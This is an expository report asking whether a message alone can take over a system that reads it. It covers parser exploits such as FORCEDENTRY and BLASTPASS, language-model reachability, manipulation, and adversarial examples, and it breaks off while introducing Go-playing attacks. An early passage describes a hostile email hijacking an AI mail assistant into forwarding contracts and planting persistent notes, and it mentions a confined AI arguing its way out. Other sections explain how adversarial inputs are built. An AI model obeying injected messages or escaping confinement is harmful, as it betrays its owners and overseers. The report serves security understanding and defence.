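# Can a message alone take over a system built to read it?

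## What it means for a message to take over its reader

Reading a message changes the reader. A web browser builds a page from the characters it receives, a spam filter sorts an email into one folder or another, and a driver who reads that a bridge has closed takes a different road. These changes are usually intended, but sometimes the writer of a message gains more influence than the reader's owner meant to give. People have broken into computers using only a malformed file, and have talked strangers into emptying their bank accounts. More speculative cases include a confined AI that argues its way to freedom and a message from space that could be dangerous to read. Security engineers, machine-learning researchers, psychologists and philosophers have each studied part of this problem, mostly separately and without a shared vocabulary.

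Here, a message is content that reaches a reader with no physical access, payment or force behind it. This excludes bribes, physical tampering, and threats from people who can carry them out. An empty threat still counts, because it has no force behind it. The reader is the program, model or person that takes in the message and changes state because of it. A reader's state is everything about it that affects what it does next. The sender is whoever or whatever composes the message, and it may be more capable than the reader. A takeover happens when the reader carries out a series of actions that the sender chose and that the reader's owner, or the reader if it is a person, would reject. The last condition excludes cases such as a phone installing its manufacturer's update, where someone else chose the actions but the owner is happy with them.

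Plenty of effects fall short of takeover. Take an AI assistant that handles the mail of a small firm, and four degrees of effect that a hostile email might have on it:

1. A wrong reading: the assistant mistakes an invoice for a newsletter.
2. One changed decision: it approves an invoice that it should have held back, then carries on as usual.
3. Control over a run of actions: it searches the mailbox for contracts and forwards them to a stranger.
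4. Control that outlasts the message or spreads to other readers: it saves a note that alters how it works next month, or sends out mail that affects other assistants in the same way.

Takeover begins when a message controls a series of its reader's actions. The scale measures control, which is a poor guide to harm. One changed decision in a hospital pharmacy can kill someone, while a hijacked series of actions may only waste a few hours.

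### A reader small enough to list

Computing textbooks often use the subway turnstile as an example of a finite-state machine, a device that is always in exactly one of a limited number of states and changes state according to its input. The turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. A real coin is a payment and a real push applies force, so to make the inputs only messages, suppose that both reach the turnstile's controller as signals along a wire. The sender can transmit these signals in any order but can do nothing else.

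| State now | Signal | Next state | What the turnstile does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | coin | Unlocked | releases the arms |
| Locked | push | Locked | nothing |
| Unlocked | coin | Unlocked | nothing |
| Unlocked | push | Locked | lets one person through, then locks |

There are infinitely many possible messages, since a string of coins and pushes can be as long as the sender likes, but their possible effects can be described in a few lines. The turnstile ends up unlocked if the last signal is a coin and locked if it is a push. Starting from locked, the arms turn once for every push that comes directly after a coin, so a message of *n* signals lets through at most *n*/2 people. No message can get two people through on one coin or open the station safe. A reader's reachable set is the set of all states and actions that some possible message could bring about in that reader.

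A sender of unlimited intelligence would work out the turnstile's table at once and find the shortest string for any result on the list, while a child pressing two buttons at random would take longer. But even that sender could not open the safe. Intelligence helps a sender search the set of reachable results, but it can't enlarge that set, which depends on how the reader works and what state it starts in.

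However, the set depends on the device as built. If ten thousand signals in quick succession overflow the controller's memory, the real turnstile can do things that its designer's table omits. A sender who discovers this has not enlarged the set, because the turnstile could already do those things. Likewise, when a message persuades a reader to acquire a new tool, the state "reader with new tool" was already reachable.

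Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the corresponding argument about minds in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. If a physical system assents on hearing a certain argument, someone could build a nearly identical system with one extra part that flips the output at that moment, so that it dissents. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion "is a property of minds that process arguments", and that no argument has it on its own. This shows only that, for any given message, a reader immune to it could exist. Yudkowsky allows that some sequence of arguments might still compel every neurologically intact human.

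### Two questions in one

Whether a message alone can take over its reader therefore depends on how much is in the reader's reachable set and how easily a sender can find a message that leads to a given part of it.

A combination lock shows why they need separate answers. Everyone knows that "open" is in the lock's reachable set, and the owner relies entirely on the cost of finding the right input. With six digits there are a million combinations, which take about eleven and a half days to try at one a second. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, sixty tries are enough. The turnstile protects the safe in a different way, by having no connection to it. Since the sender's ability bears only on the search, removing a state from the reachable set protects against every sender, however capable, while hiding the way to it protects only against senders up to some level of skill.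 (The lock that clicks is the worrying case. Many real readers give a sender that kind of feedback.)

### Parsers, networks, agents and people

A parser is the part of a program that turns raw input into a structure the program can use, for instance the bytes of an image file into a grid of coloured dots. It is the system most like the turnstile, with definite states and definite rules, but it has far more states. A program with a single kilobyte of working memory has 2^8192 possible memory contents, a figure with nearly 2,500 digits, and ordinary programs use millions of times more memory than that. Nobody can check them all to see which ones some input could produce, so programmers reason about the states they intended and hope that the input cannot lead to others.

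A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers, with no hand-written rules to inspect. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of numbers, adds others, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts those numbers, the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. If the network only sorts pictures into a thousand categories, its possible outputs make a short list, and the worst that can happen is a wrong answer, unless someone connects its answers to a brake or a gate. Its internal states, and the pictures that lead to each answer, cannot be listed so easily. Even for small colour images, 224 pixels on a side, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

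Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for several common network designs, every possible output has some input that produces it, almost regardless of training. Many modern networks consist of blocks that compute *f*(N(*x*)) + *x*, where *x* is the input, N rescales it to a bounded size, and *f* is the continuous function the block has learned. Because N(*x*) is bounded, the size of *f*(N(*x*)) never exceeds some number *M*, however large *x* becomes. To produce a chosen output *y*, the block needs an input *x* that equals *y* − *f*(N(*x*)). That expression always stays inside a ball of radius *M* + |*y*|. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the input that produces *y*. A stack of such blocks has the same property.

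One of their examples is a robot controller of this type. For almost any sequence of movements, safe or not, there is some sequence of observations, such as a video clip played to the robot, that would induce it. The theorem assumes a sender who can set the network's input numbers freely. The user of a language model can only type text, so the theorem does not directly cover typed prompts. It also proves that an input exists without giving an efficient way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab do not find the difficulty of the search very reassuring, since an attacker needs to succeed only in some cases. They also point out that the sender must know the desired output in detail. Someone who wants to make a model recite a dangerous text this way must already have the text, but an attacker may well know the flight path that makes a drone hit a building.

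A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A model connected to email, a browser or a command line becomes an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines AI agents more generally, by their ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe the agent's work as a loop in which the model produces an action from its context, the world responds, and the response joins the context for the next action. They treat anyone who injects text into this loop as a controller in the engineering sense. Like the sender of a message, this controller chooses the text and watches the resulting actions but cannot read or write the model's internal state.

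In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues defined the reachable set of a language model as all the outputs that some input would produce from a given starting text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts, far too many to try one by one. They instead ran an automatic search on three models that are small and old by today's standards, using starting texts from Wikipedia. Prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the correct next token at least 97% of the time, and tokens from among the 75 that the model had ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the lowest-ranked tokens the most likely. Controlling one token is much less than controlling a run of actions, but the results show that a message may still be able to make a model do something it almost never does.

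In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that, in theory, a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute anything a computer can if it gets the right prompt. The prompt spells out a program, and the model works through it, writing down each step. No general method can predict what such a model will do with every message, because no general method can predict what every program will do. The result assumes exact arithmetic and room for as many steps as the program needs, which commercial models lack.

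However, being able to reach many outputs is weaker than being able to get any output from any starting point. *GenCtrl* (2026) calls the stronger property controllability, and its estimates suggest that current language and image models seldom have it, even on simple tasks. These estimates rest on sampling. In the method that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, one divides the possible outcomes into *Q* groups, tries *J* random messages and records which groups turn up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trials will find every group that a random message hits with a chance of at least ε, provided *J* is at least *Q* and at least log(δ/*Q*)/log(1 − ε). For a hundred groups, δ of 5% and ε of 1%, that makes 757 trials. An outcome that only one random message in a billion brings about would need more than seven billion. Sampling can therefore miss rare outcomes that a capable sender, who does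 not pick messages at random, could still bring about.

The last reader is a person, who has no table of states or file of weights. A sender cannot test a message repeatedly on an exact copy, because no copies exist, and each attempt changes the person slightly. A person's state includes a lifetime of memory, so the same sentence may move one reader and bore another, and its effect may depend on whether it comes from a friend or a stranger. Everything anyone has done because of something they read or heard, from buying shoes to joining a war, is in some person's set of actions that a message can cause. Unlike a parser, a person can also put a letter down, sleep on it and ask somebody else.

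### Persuasion, manipulation and the need to stay open

When a message makes a parser or a mail assistant misbehave, whether the influence was improper usually depends on what the owner wanted. A person has no owner, and much of what others say to us is legitimately meant to change our minds. For people, then, whether influence is improper has to depend on how it works.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes kinds of influence by how they work. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Coercion forcibly narrows the person's choices. The study counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion, but this report uses "persuasion"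 only for influence through reasons that people can weigh, and "manipulation" for influence that deceives them or bypasses their judgement.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, reviews the main candidates and finds cases that each gets wrong. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, a strict reading excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the victim notices, and a loose reading includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. A definition based on trickery covers what Iago does to Othello but leaves out peer pressure, and one based on pressure leaves out pure misdirection. Knowing that every sentence in a message is true doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. A surgeon can accurately describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality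 rate, and patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate.

Sometimes the words of a message don't settle whether it manipulates its reader. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt supports the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's behavioural requirements. The distinction between persuasion and coercion also applies, somewhat awkwardly, to readers that are not people. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent persuades another when the second uses the information in its reasoning and comes to prefer the requested action. The first coerces the second by threatening things the second depends on, such as its tools or the completion of its task.

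A reader could escape manipulation by ignoring every message, but would then learn nothing from them. Suppose an announcement tells a traveller which of eight trains is running. To learn from it, the traveller must be able to form any of eight beliefs, depending on what it says. On any given day seven of those beliefs are false, and a liar needs to induce only one. The traveller cannot rule out those seven for good, because one of them will be true tomorrow. Checking the timetable or asking the guard makes a false belief less likely, but such checks take time and will lead the traveller to reject some honest announcements too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in designing a chat interface that flags manipulative tactics, where poorly calibrated warnings can leave people too sceptical of what AI systems tell them in general.

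## Programs that execute what they read

In the 1990s people forwarded one another a warning about an email called "Good Times", which would supposedly ruin the computer of anyone who read it. Experts laughed at the warning because email was plain text, and mail programs only displayed it. Within a few years, as *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) recounts, mail programs could show formatted pages and run code embedded in them, and the same experts were advising everybody not to open email from strangers.

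Like the turnstile, the plain-text mail program had a reachable set small enough to describe. Its successors could, by design, run code sent by a stranger. Most software takeovers don't need such a feature, though. They begin when a sender notices an assumption that a programmer made about the input.

### How input becomes control

Suppose a program asks for a name and sets aside room for twenty characters. The programmer assumed that no name would be longer, so the code that copies the name into memory doesn't check its length. Programs usually keep their data in the same memory as the information that controls how they run, so any extra characters overwrite whatever comes next. That may be the address of the instruction the program should run once it has finished with the name. If so, whoever wrote the name can replace that address and choose what the program does next.

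A writer using the name Aleph One made this trick, the buffer overflow, widely known in 1996. At the time, the long "name" usually contained the attacker's own instructions, and one defence was to stop computers from running anything stored in the areas meant for data. In 1997 another researcher, under the pseudonym Solar Designer, showed that attackers didn't need to supply instructions, because the program already contained useful ones. By 2000 others were stringing together pieces of a program's existing code, and could write almost any program that way. Bratus and colleagues point out that even the original trick relied on the program's own code to copy the name and make the jump.

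Some of the borrowed pieces were intended features. C's standard printing function fills in placeholders in a template, and one little-known placeholder stores a number in memory instead of printing one. A stranger who can supply the template can therefore change the program's memory.

Researchers came to describe these attacks as programming. In this view, the target contains a machine that nobody designed, whose instructions are odd side effects of the target's normal work, and the crafted input is a program for that machine. *What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list on the subject, traces the name "weird machine" to a 2009 talk.

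### Every format is a language

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argued in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that many of these failures begin in the design of the format, before anyone writes a parser. Their approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In the theory of computation, a language is a set of strings, so the set of all valid messages in an input format is a language. A parser's first task is to decide whether a message belongs to that set, and how hard that is depends on what the format allows.

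| The format allows | Example | Weakest machine that can check it | Can a general method tell whether two parsers always agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed patterns | a date | a finite-state machine, like the turnstile | yes |
| nesting to any depth | brackets in a database query | the same, plus a stack of brackets still to close | for some formats |
| one part whose value sets the structure of another | a length field in an internet packet | a computer with memory in proportion to the message | no |
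| embedded programs | a PDF file containing JavaScript | a full computer, which may never finish | no |

No parser for a format in the bottom row can correctly accept or reject every message and always finish. Testing cannot remove this limit, which Sassaman and colleagues think explains why some formats seem to need security fixes indefinitely. They recommend designing formats as near the top of the table as possible and using a parser no more powerful than the format requires.

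A checker that is too weak also fails. Many websites build a database query by inserting a visitor's text into a template, and a visitor who types the database's own punctuation can turn part of that text into a command. Several research groups tried to block this attack with finite-state checkers, which cannot count how deeply brackets nest. One group reported that this limit caused no trouble with real queries, but Sassaman and colleagues found four rules in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, that do cause trouble. Their own tool, Dejector, starts from a list of queries known to be good, cuts the database's grammar down to the rules those queries use, and rejects any query with a different structure.

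The last column of the table matters when a message passes through several programs. An authority vouches for a website by signing a certificate that contains the site's name. Sassaman and colleagues describe a case in which the authority's software read the whole name, while some browsers stopped at a special character in the middle. An attacker could legitimately obtain a certificate for the long name and use it to impersonate the owner of the short one, without making either program crash or run foreign code.

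*Language-theoretic Security*, the LANGSEC movement's own summary, describes full recognition of the input as the only way to build trustworthy software that takes untrusted input. The table supports only part of this claim. A format's place in the table shows how hard it is to check every valid message, but a programmer can miscount even in a parser for the simplest format. A programmer can also make a hard format manageable by accepting only part of it, such as PDF files without scripts, though the software will then reject some legitimate files. Neither objection undermines the movement's practical advice to check the whole message before acting on any of it.

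### A definition of an exploit, and a program without one

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien built a theory on the kind of difference that existed between the turnstile's printed table and the turnstile as built. A programmer has an intended machine in mind, with definite states and rules, and writes a program that imitates it on a general-purpose computer. Most states of the computer's memory don't correspond to any state of the intended machine. Dullien calls these weird states, except for the harmless intermediate ones that occur as the program moves between two intended states.

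A program in a weird state keeps applying its ordinary rules to contents they weren't designed to handle. Each new input triggers one of those rules, and the sender chooses the inputs. The inputs therefore act as instructions for an unintended computer, called the weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property of the intended machine.

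Dullien tests the definition on a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. Anyone who sends a password gets its secret back, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords and secrets are all 32-bit numbers, so a stranger who makes *n* attempts should obtain a given secret with probability at most *n*/2^32. Dullien then lets the attacker flip any single bit in the server's main memory, once, at any time.

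One version of the server keeps its pairs in a chain, where each entry records the location of the next. Flipping a bit in one of those locations makes the program read from a slightly wrong place and treat one kind of number as another. After a few ordinary requests, the program gives the attacker a secret that another user had stored.

The other version keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches all 5,000 rows every time. A flipped bit there can only change a password, change a secret, blank a password, blank a secret, or give two rows the same password. It can't send the program to the wrong location, because the table doesn't store locations. Dullien proves that an attacker without the flip could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra requests. By the formula above, those requests improve the attacker's odds by at most 10,000/2^32, or about two in a million.

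Both versions do the same job, and both execute their own instructions in the proper order throughout the attack. Control-flow integrity, a popular class of defences, checks that order, so it would not have detected the attack. The result also shows that an attacker needs little complexity, since a chain of entries and a few standard operations were enough for the attack. However, the proof of safety covers only a 45-line program and a single flipped bit. Dullien considers such proofs extremely difficult for large programs, and cites several flaws that most experts thought harmless until somebody exploited them.

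*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) argues that the definition is too narrow. A program can do something its design rules out without ever entering a weird state, for example by moving between two legitimate states that the design does not connect. The paper counts this as an exploit too.

### FORCEDENTRY

In 2021 the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, found a weird machine on a Saudi activist's iPhone. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) attributed the attack to NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware lets government clients take over phones. The attack also worked on Apple's computers and watches. The Citizen Lab shared a sample with Project Zero, Google's team for studying serious security flaws, where Beer and Groß worked out how it operated and published an account that December.

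The victim did not have to click on anything. The sender needed only the victim's phone number or Apple account name to send an image by iMessage, and the phone began processing the image before showing it. Beer and Groß call this kind of attack "a weapon against which there is no defense", other than not using a device.

Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop endlessly, so iMessage made an edited copy of every incoming file whose name ended in ".gif". The copying routine ignored the name and worked out the format from the contents. Anyone with the phone's number could therefore send it files in more than twenty image formats, which exposed what Beer and Groß guess were hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The file NSO sent as a GIF was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans.

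JBIG2 makes files small by exploiting repetition. A page of English contains hundreds of letter e's, and a JBIG2 file can store one of them with a list of the places where it appears. Printed copies of a letter differ slightly, so the file can also include corrections. The parser applies a correction by combining the pixels already on the page with new ones, using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. With XOR, each black pixel in the correction flips the pixel beneath it.

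The parser also had an arithmetic flaw. It counted the stored shapes in a variable of fixed size, and a crafted file could push the count past its maximum, so that it wrapped around to a small number. The parser then set aside too little memory, and the resulting memory corruption removed the limits of the page, so drawing commands meant for pixels could read and alter other parts of the program's memory.

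Once it arrived, the attack still had to calculate where its targets were in memory before it could take over the phone, because phones place things at partly random locations. Attacks on web browsers do this calculation in JavaScript, but a JBIG2 parser has no scripting language and reads its file only once. It does have logical operations, which are equivalent to a processor's logic gates when they act on single bits.

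| A | B | A AND B | A NAND B = (A AND B) XOR 1 | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

XOR with a constant 1 flips a bit, so AND followed by that XOR makes a gate called NAND. NAND is enough to build every other gate. A NAND with the same bit on both inputs is a NOT, a NAND followed by a NOT is an AND, and a NAND with a NOT in front of each input is an OR. These three gates can reproduce any truth table. For each row whose output should be 1, AND and NOT gates make a circuit that outputs 1 for that row alone, and OR gates combine these circuits.

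The same table can also be used to do arithmetic. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so adding bits A and B means writing down A XOR B and carrying A AND B. Sixty-four of these stages, each also adding the carry from the stage before, can add two 64-bit numbers.

NSO's engineers built a small computer out of more than 70,000 drawing commands in the image. It had registers (stores for single numbers), a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. It searched the phone's memory, did the necessary sums and began the next part of the attack, an escape from the restricted process that handled the image. Beer and Groß thought the exploit was one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

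JBIG2 could not have done this without the counting error, since its corrections would have changed only the page. In a format with no logical operations, the counting error might have caused little more than a crash. An engineer who reviewed only the format or only the error could reasonably have missed the danger. LangSec and Dullien's theory both predict trouble from such combinations.

Apple fixed the counting error on 13 September 2021, in version 14.8 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Two later updates closed the route that messages had taken to the faulty code. Version 15.0, a week later, moved all GIF processing into BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages. A sandbox is a process with so few permissions that code which takes it over can do little else. Version 14.8.1, in October, reduced the number of formats that the old route accepted. The first update stopped one known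 exploit, while the later ones kept strangers from reaching whole formats, including any undiscovered flaws in them.

### BLASTPASS and later attacks on phones

Two years later the Citizen Lab found another NSO attack, on an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. Apple issued a fix in iOS 16.6.1 on 7 September 2023. Beer's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) notes that the two attacks were alike. In both, an image in a compressed format arrived by iMessage under a false file name and attacked the phone without a click. The format was now WebP, which dates from 2010 and can also transform pixels in sequence, so Beer expected to find another computer made of drawing commands.

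The compressed picture took up only about a kilobyte, and all it did was trigger a single flaw. To unpack a WebP image, the parser first builds a decoding table. It reserved only enough memory for a table built from valid instructions, but it didn't check the instructions until after it had built the table. Invalid instructions could therefore make it write past the end of that memory before the check failed. LangSec advises checking the instructions before building the table. The other five and a half megabytes of the file were metadata that arranged the phone's memory so that this small error would overwrite something important.

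FORCEDENTRY needed a computer to work out addresses in the phone's memory. The senders of BLASTPASS already knew the addresses and wrote them into the message. Beer suspects that they had obtained them with an earlier attack through HomeKit, Apple's system for household devices, but could not confirm it. A weird machine is therefore only one way to get the addresses, and a sender who has an easier way will not bother to build one.

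BLASTPASS ran inside the BlastDoor sandbox, so the attack needed a further stage. Its code waited for another iMessage containing the key to unlock that stage, which Beer thinks very likely held an escape from the sandbox. Such isolation forces attackers to find and link more flaws, but it does not necessarily reduce the amount of code that strangers can reach. Beer argues that reducing this code should now be a top priority.

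Attacks of this type continued in January and early February 2025, when somebody infected the iPhones of two European journalists with Graphite, spyware from the company Paragon. According to Help Net Security's *iOS zero-click attacks used to deliver Graphite spyware (CVE-2025-43200)*, the attack exploited a logic error in how the phone processed a photo or video shared through an iCloud link, and the journalists apparently did not have to open it.

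Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) documents an iMessage attack that installed Pegasus, without a click, on the phone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement between December 2025 and January 2026. Pegasus lets its operator do anything the phone's owner can and secretly turn on the microphone and camera. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the vulnerability by iOS 18.4.1. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) dates that release to April 2025, more than seven months before the infection, which suggests the phone was running older software.

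Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that at least 14 people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026, and the rector of the University of Belgrade was the victim of a separate Pegasus attack that year. Spyware got onto the Android phone of another member of the student movement after police had confiscated it, so that case involved physical access, not just a message. An online advertisement does count as a message, and *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign that used advertisements to infect the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists.

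These are the attacks that investigators caught, often because Apple had warned the device's owner, who then asked for help. Nobody knows how many others there were. In August 2026, Apple warned users in 110 countries, but a warning means only that Apple suspects an attempt.

People at high risk can switch on Apple's Lockdown Mode, which disables many of the features that attackers have used. WhatsApp has a similar setting that blocks attachments from anyone outside the user's contacts. Such settings protect even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, because a file can't exploit a parser that never receives it. However, users can't receive files from strangers, which may mean a journalist loses a source.

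### A parser that can only accept or reject

Bratus and colleagues compare an exploit to a constructive proof because running it shows that the program can reach a state people had thought impossible. Showing that no message can put a program into a given state requires a proof that covers every possible message, which is easy if the format is simple enough.

Suppose a form accepts a date as eight digits, so that 20240229 means 29 February 2024. Of the 100 million possible eight-digit strings, 3,652,425 are real dates in the years 0000 to 9999 under today's calendar rules. A message can be any length and contain any characters, so nobody can test every one. But a machine that reads one character at a time needs very little memory to check whether a message is a valid date.

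| After reading | What the machine has to remember | States |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | that it is at the start | 1 |
| 1st digit | whether the digit was even | 2 |
| 2nd digit | whether the first two digits form a multiple of four | 2 |
| 3rd digit | which next digits would make a leap year | 3 |
| 4th digit | whether it is a leap year | 2 |
| 5th digit | whether the month begins with 1 and, if not, whether it is a leap year | 3 |
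| 6th digit | whether the month has 28, 29, 30 or 31 days | 4 |
| 7th digit | which final digits are possible | 5 |
| 8th digit | that the date is valid | 1 |
| anything that does not fit | that the message has failed | 1 |

That makes 24 states. A character stored as one byte has 256 possible values, so the machine's table of rules has 24 × 256 = 6,144 entries, and a computer can check them all in an instant. A ninth character moves the machine from the valid state to the failed state, which it can never leave.

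The table implies that the machine accepts every real date and nothing else. It takes one step per character, so it always finishes. It can only accept or reject, because none of its 24 states does anything else. This is true no matter how intelligent the sender is or how long the message is.

Useful formats are more complicated, but some of them have parsers with proofs. In 2011, Sassaman and colleagues already cited tools for building parsers proved to be correct and to always finish. A later tool, EverParse from Microsoft Research, is in everyday use. A programmer describes a binary format in a special notation, and EverParse generates a parser in C and a software-checked proof.

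The proofs in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) show that the parser never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and that its arithmetic never wraps round, as the counter in FORCEDENTRY did. They also show that it never fetches the same piece of a message twice, so nobody can swap the piece between the check and the use, and that it accepts exactly the messages that fit the programmer's description. By 2022 these parsers had been running inside Windows for a year, mostly in the networking code of Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for running several virtual computers on one machine. They had replaced handwritten parsers for nearly a hundred kinds of message, in formats where one part can determine the size of another.

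The proofs assume that the proof-checking software is right, that the translation into C and then into machine instructions preserves the meaning, and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. The last assumption sometimes fails. Dullien lists faulty hardware among the causes of weird states, and has helped exploit memory chips in which heavy use of some cells flips bits in their neighbours. The proofs also take the programmer's description of the format as given, so if that description allows dangerous input, a parser that follows it will accept that input.

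They also don't cover the code that uses the message afterwards. For example, the date machine correctly accepts 30000101, but a payroll program may then have to calculate a pension for an employee whose birth year is recorded as 3000.

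## Inputs built to mislead neural networks and human senses

An adversarial example is an input changed, often very slightly, so that a neural network misreads it. For example, a network may label an altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich, even though people still see a bus. A programmer can prove a date parser correct because the rules for valid dates are short and exact, but nobody has written such rules for recognizing a school bus in a photograph. Engineers instead train a network on labelled examples and measure how often it labels new photographs correctly, which tells them little about how it will label pictures made to fool it.

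### The worst input nearby

Let *x* be a picture, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let *y* be its correct label. The loss, *L*(*x*, *y*), measures how badly the network's answer for *x* fits the label *y*. An attacker chooses a small distance ε and looks for the change *r* that achieves

max *L*(*x* + *r*, *y*), over all *r* with ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε.

The adversarial example is *x* + *r*, the input within distance ε of the normal input *x* that gives the highest loss for the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimizes the loss for that label instead. The two common distance measures are the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. Under the maximum norm, no brightness value may change by more than ε. The Euclidean norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to ε, so a few values can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

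The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it reads grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A total above zero means "bus" and one below zero means "ostrich". A photograph of a bus scores +0.5.

The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is a hundredth of the way from black to white, too little for anyone to notice. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes add up to 1.0, so the bus now scores −0.5.

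Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the score would typically move by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times less. Even extensive testing on noisy pictures could therefore miss the problem. A picture with four times as many pixels lets the attacker move the score four times as far with changes that are just as hard to see.

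### How researchers explained the effect

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every picture and every network they tried. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes made every answer wrong, whereas random noise about sixteen times as large left half the answers correct, even though people could hardly read the digits.

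Digits altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different examples. The second network misread between 2% and 87% of the altered digits, depending on the pair. An attacker who can't examine the target can therefore use a substitute network to develop the attack.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks can be misled because they are too regular, and behave much like the classifier with 10,000 weights. An attacker who changes *n* inputs by ε each can move the output by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

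The procedure that calculates how to adjust a deep network's weights in training can also calculate how each pixel of an image affects the loss, the measure of the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raised the loss. This one-step method made a deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits. Another network labeled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes about as small as an ordinary image file can record.

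Later measurements counted against the linear explanation. Many networks divide their possible inputs into a huge number of regions and apply a different linear formula in each, so if the explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the path from one to the other crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The linear explanation still shows how tiny changes can add up, and it fully explains why linear classifiers fail, but it can't fully explain why deep networks do.

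Another explanation starts from the fact that the same pictures fool different networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) summarise a proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on features that predict an object's label but don't define the object. For instance, a faint texture might be common in photographs of dogs. A network trained only to be accurate will use this real clue, but an attacker can easily add the texture to a picture of a cat.

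Ilyas's group tested the idea by altering pictures until a network gave a chosen wrong label, then training a new network on those pictures with the wrong labels. The training set would look like nonsense to a person, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. If this view is right, higher accuracy on ordinary pictures won't necessarily make a network harder to fool, because the fragile clues contribute to that accuracy.

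The most popular defence is adversarial training, which adds freshly made adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it cut the error rate on digits altered by their method from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81%.

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem left open where an input that produces a chosen output lies and how hard it is to find. Adversarial examples show that such an input can differ only slightly from an ordinary picture, and that a search can find it quickly. But a misread picture is only the first degree of effect, or the second if something acts on the network's answer.

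### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

A player in a game can send an opponent a series of messages, in the form of legal moves, and adapt each one to the reply. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

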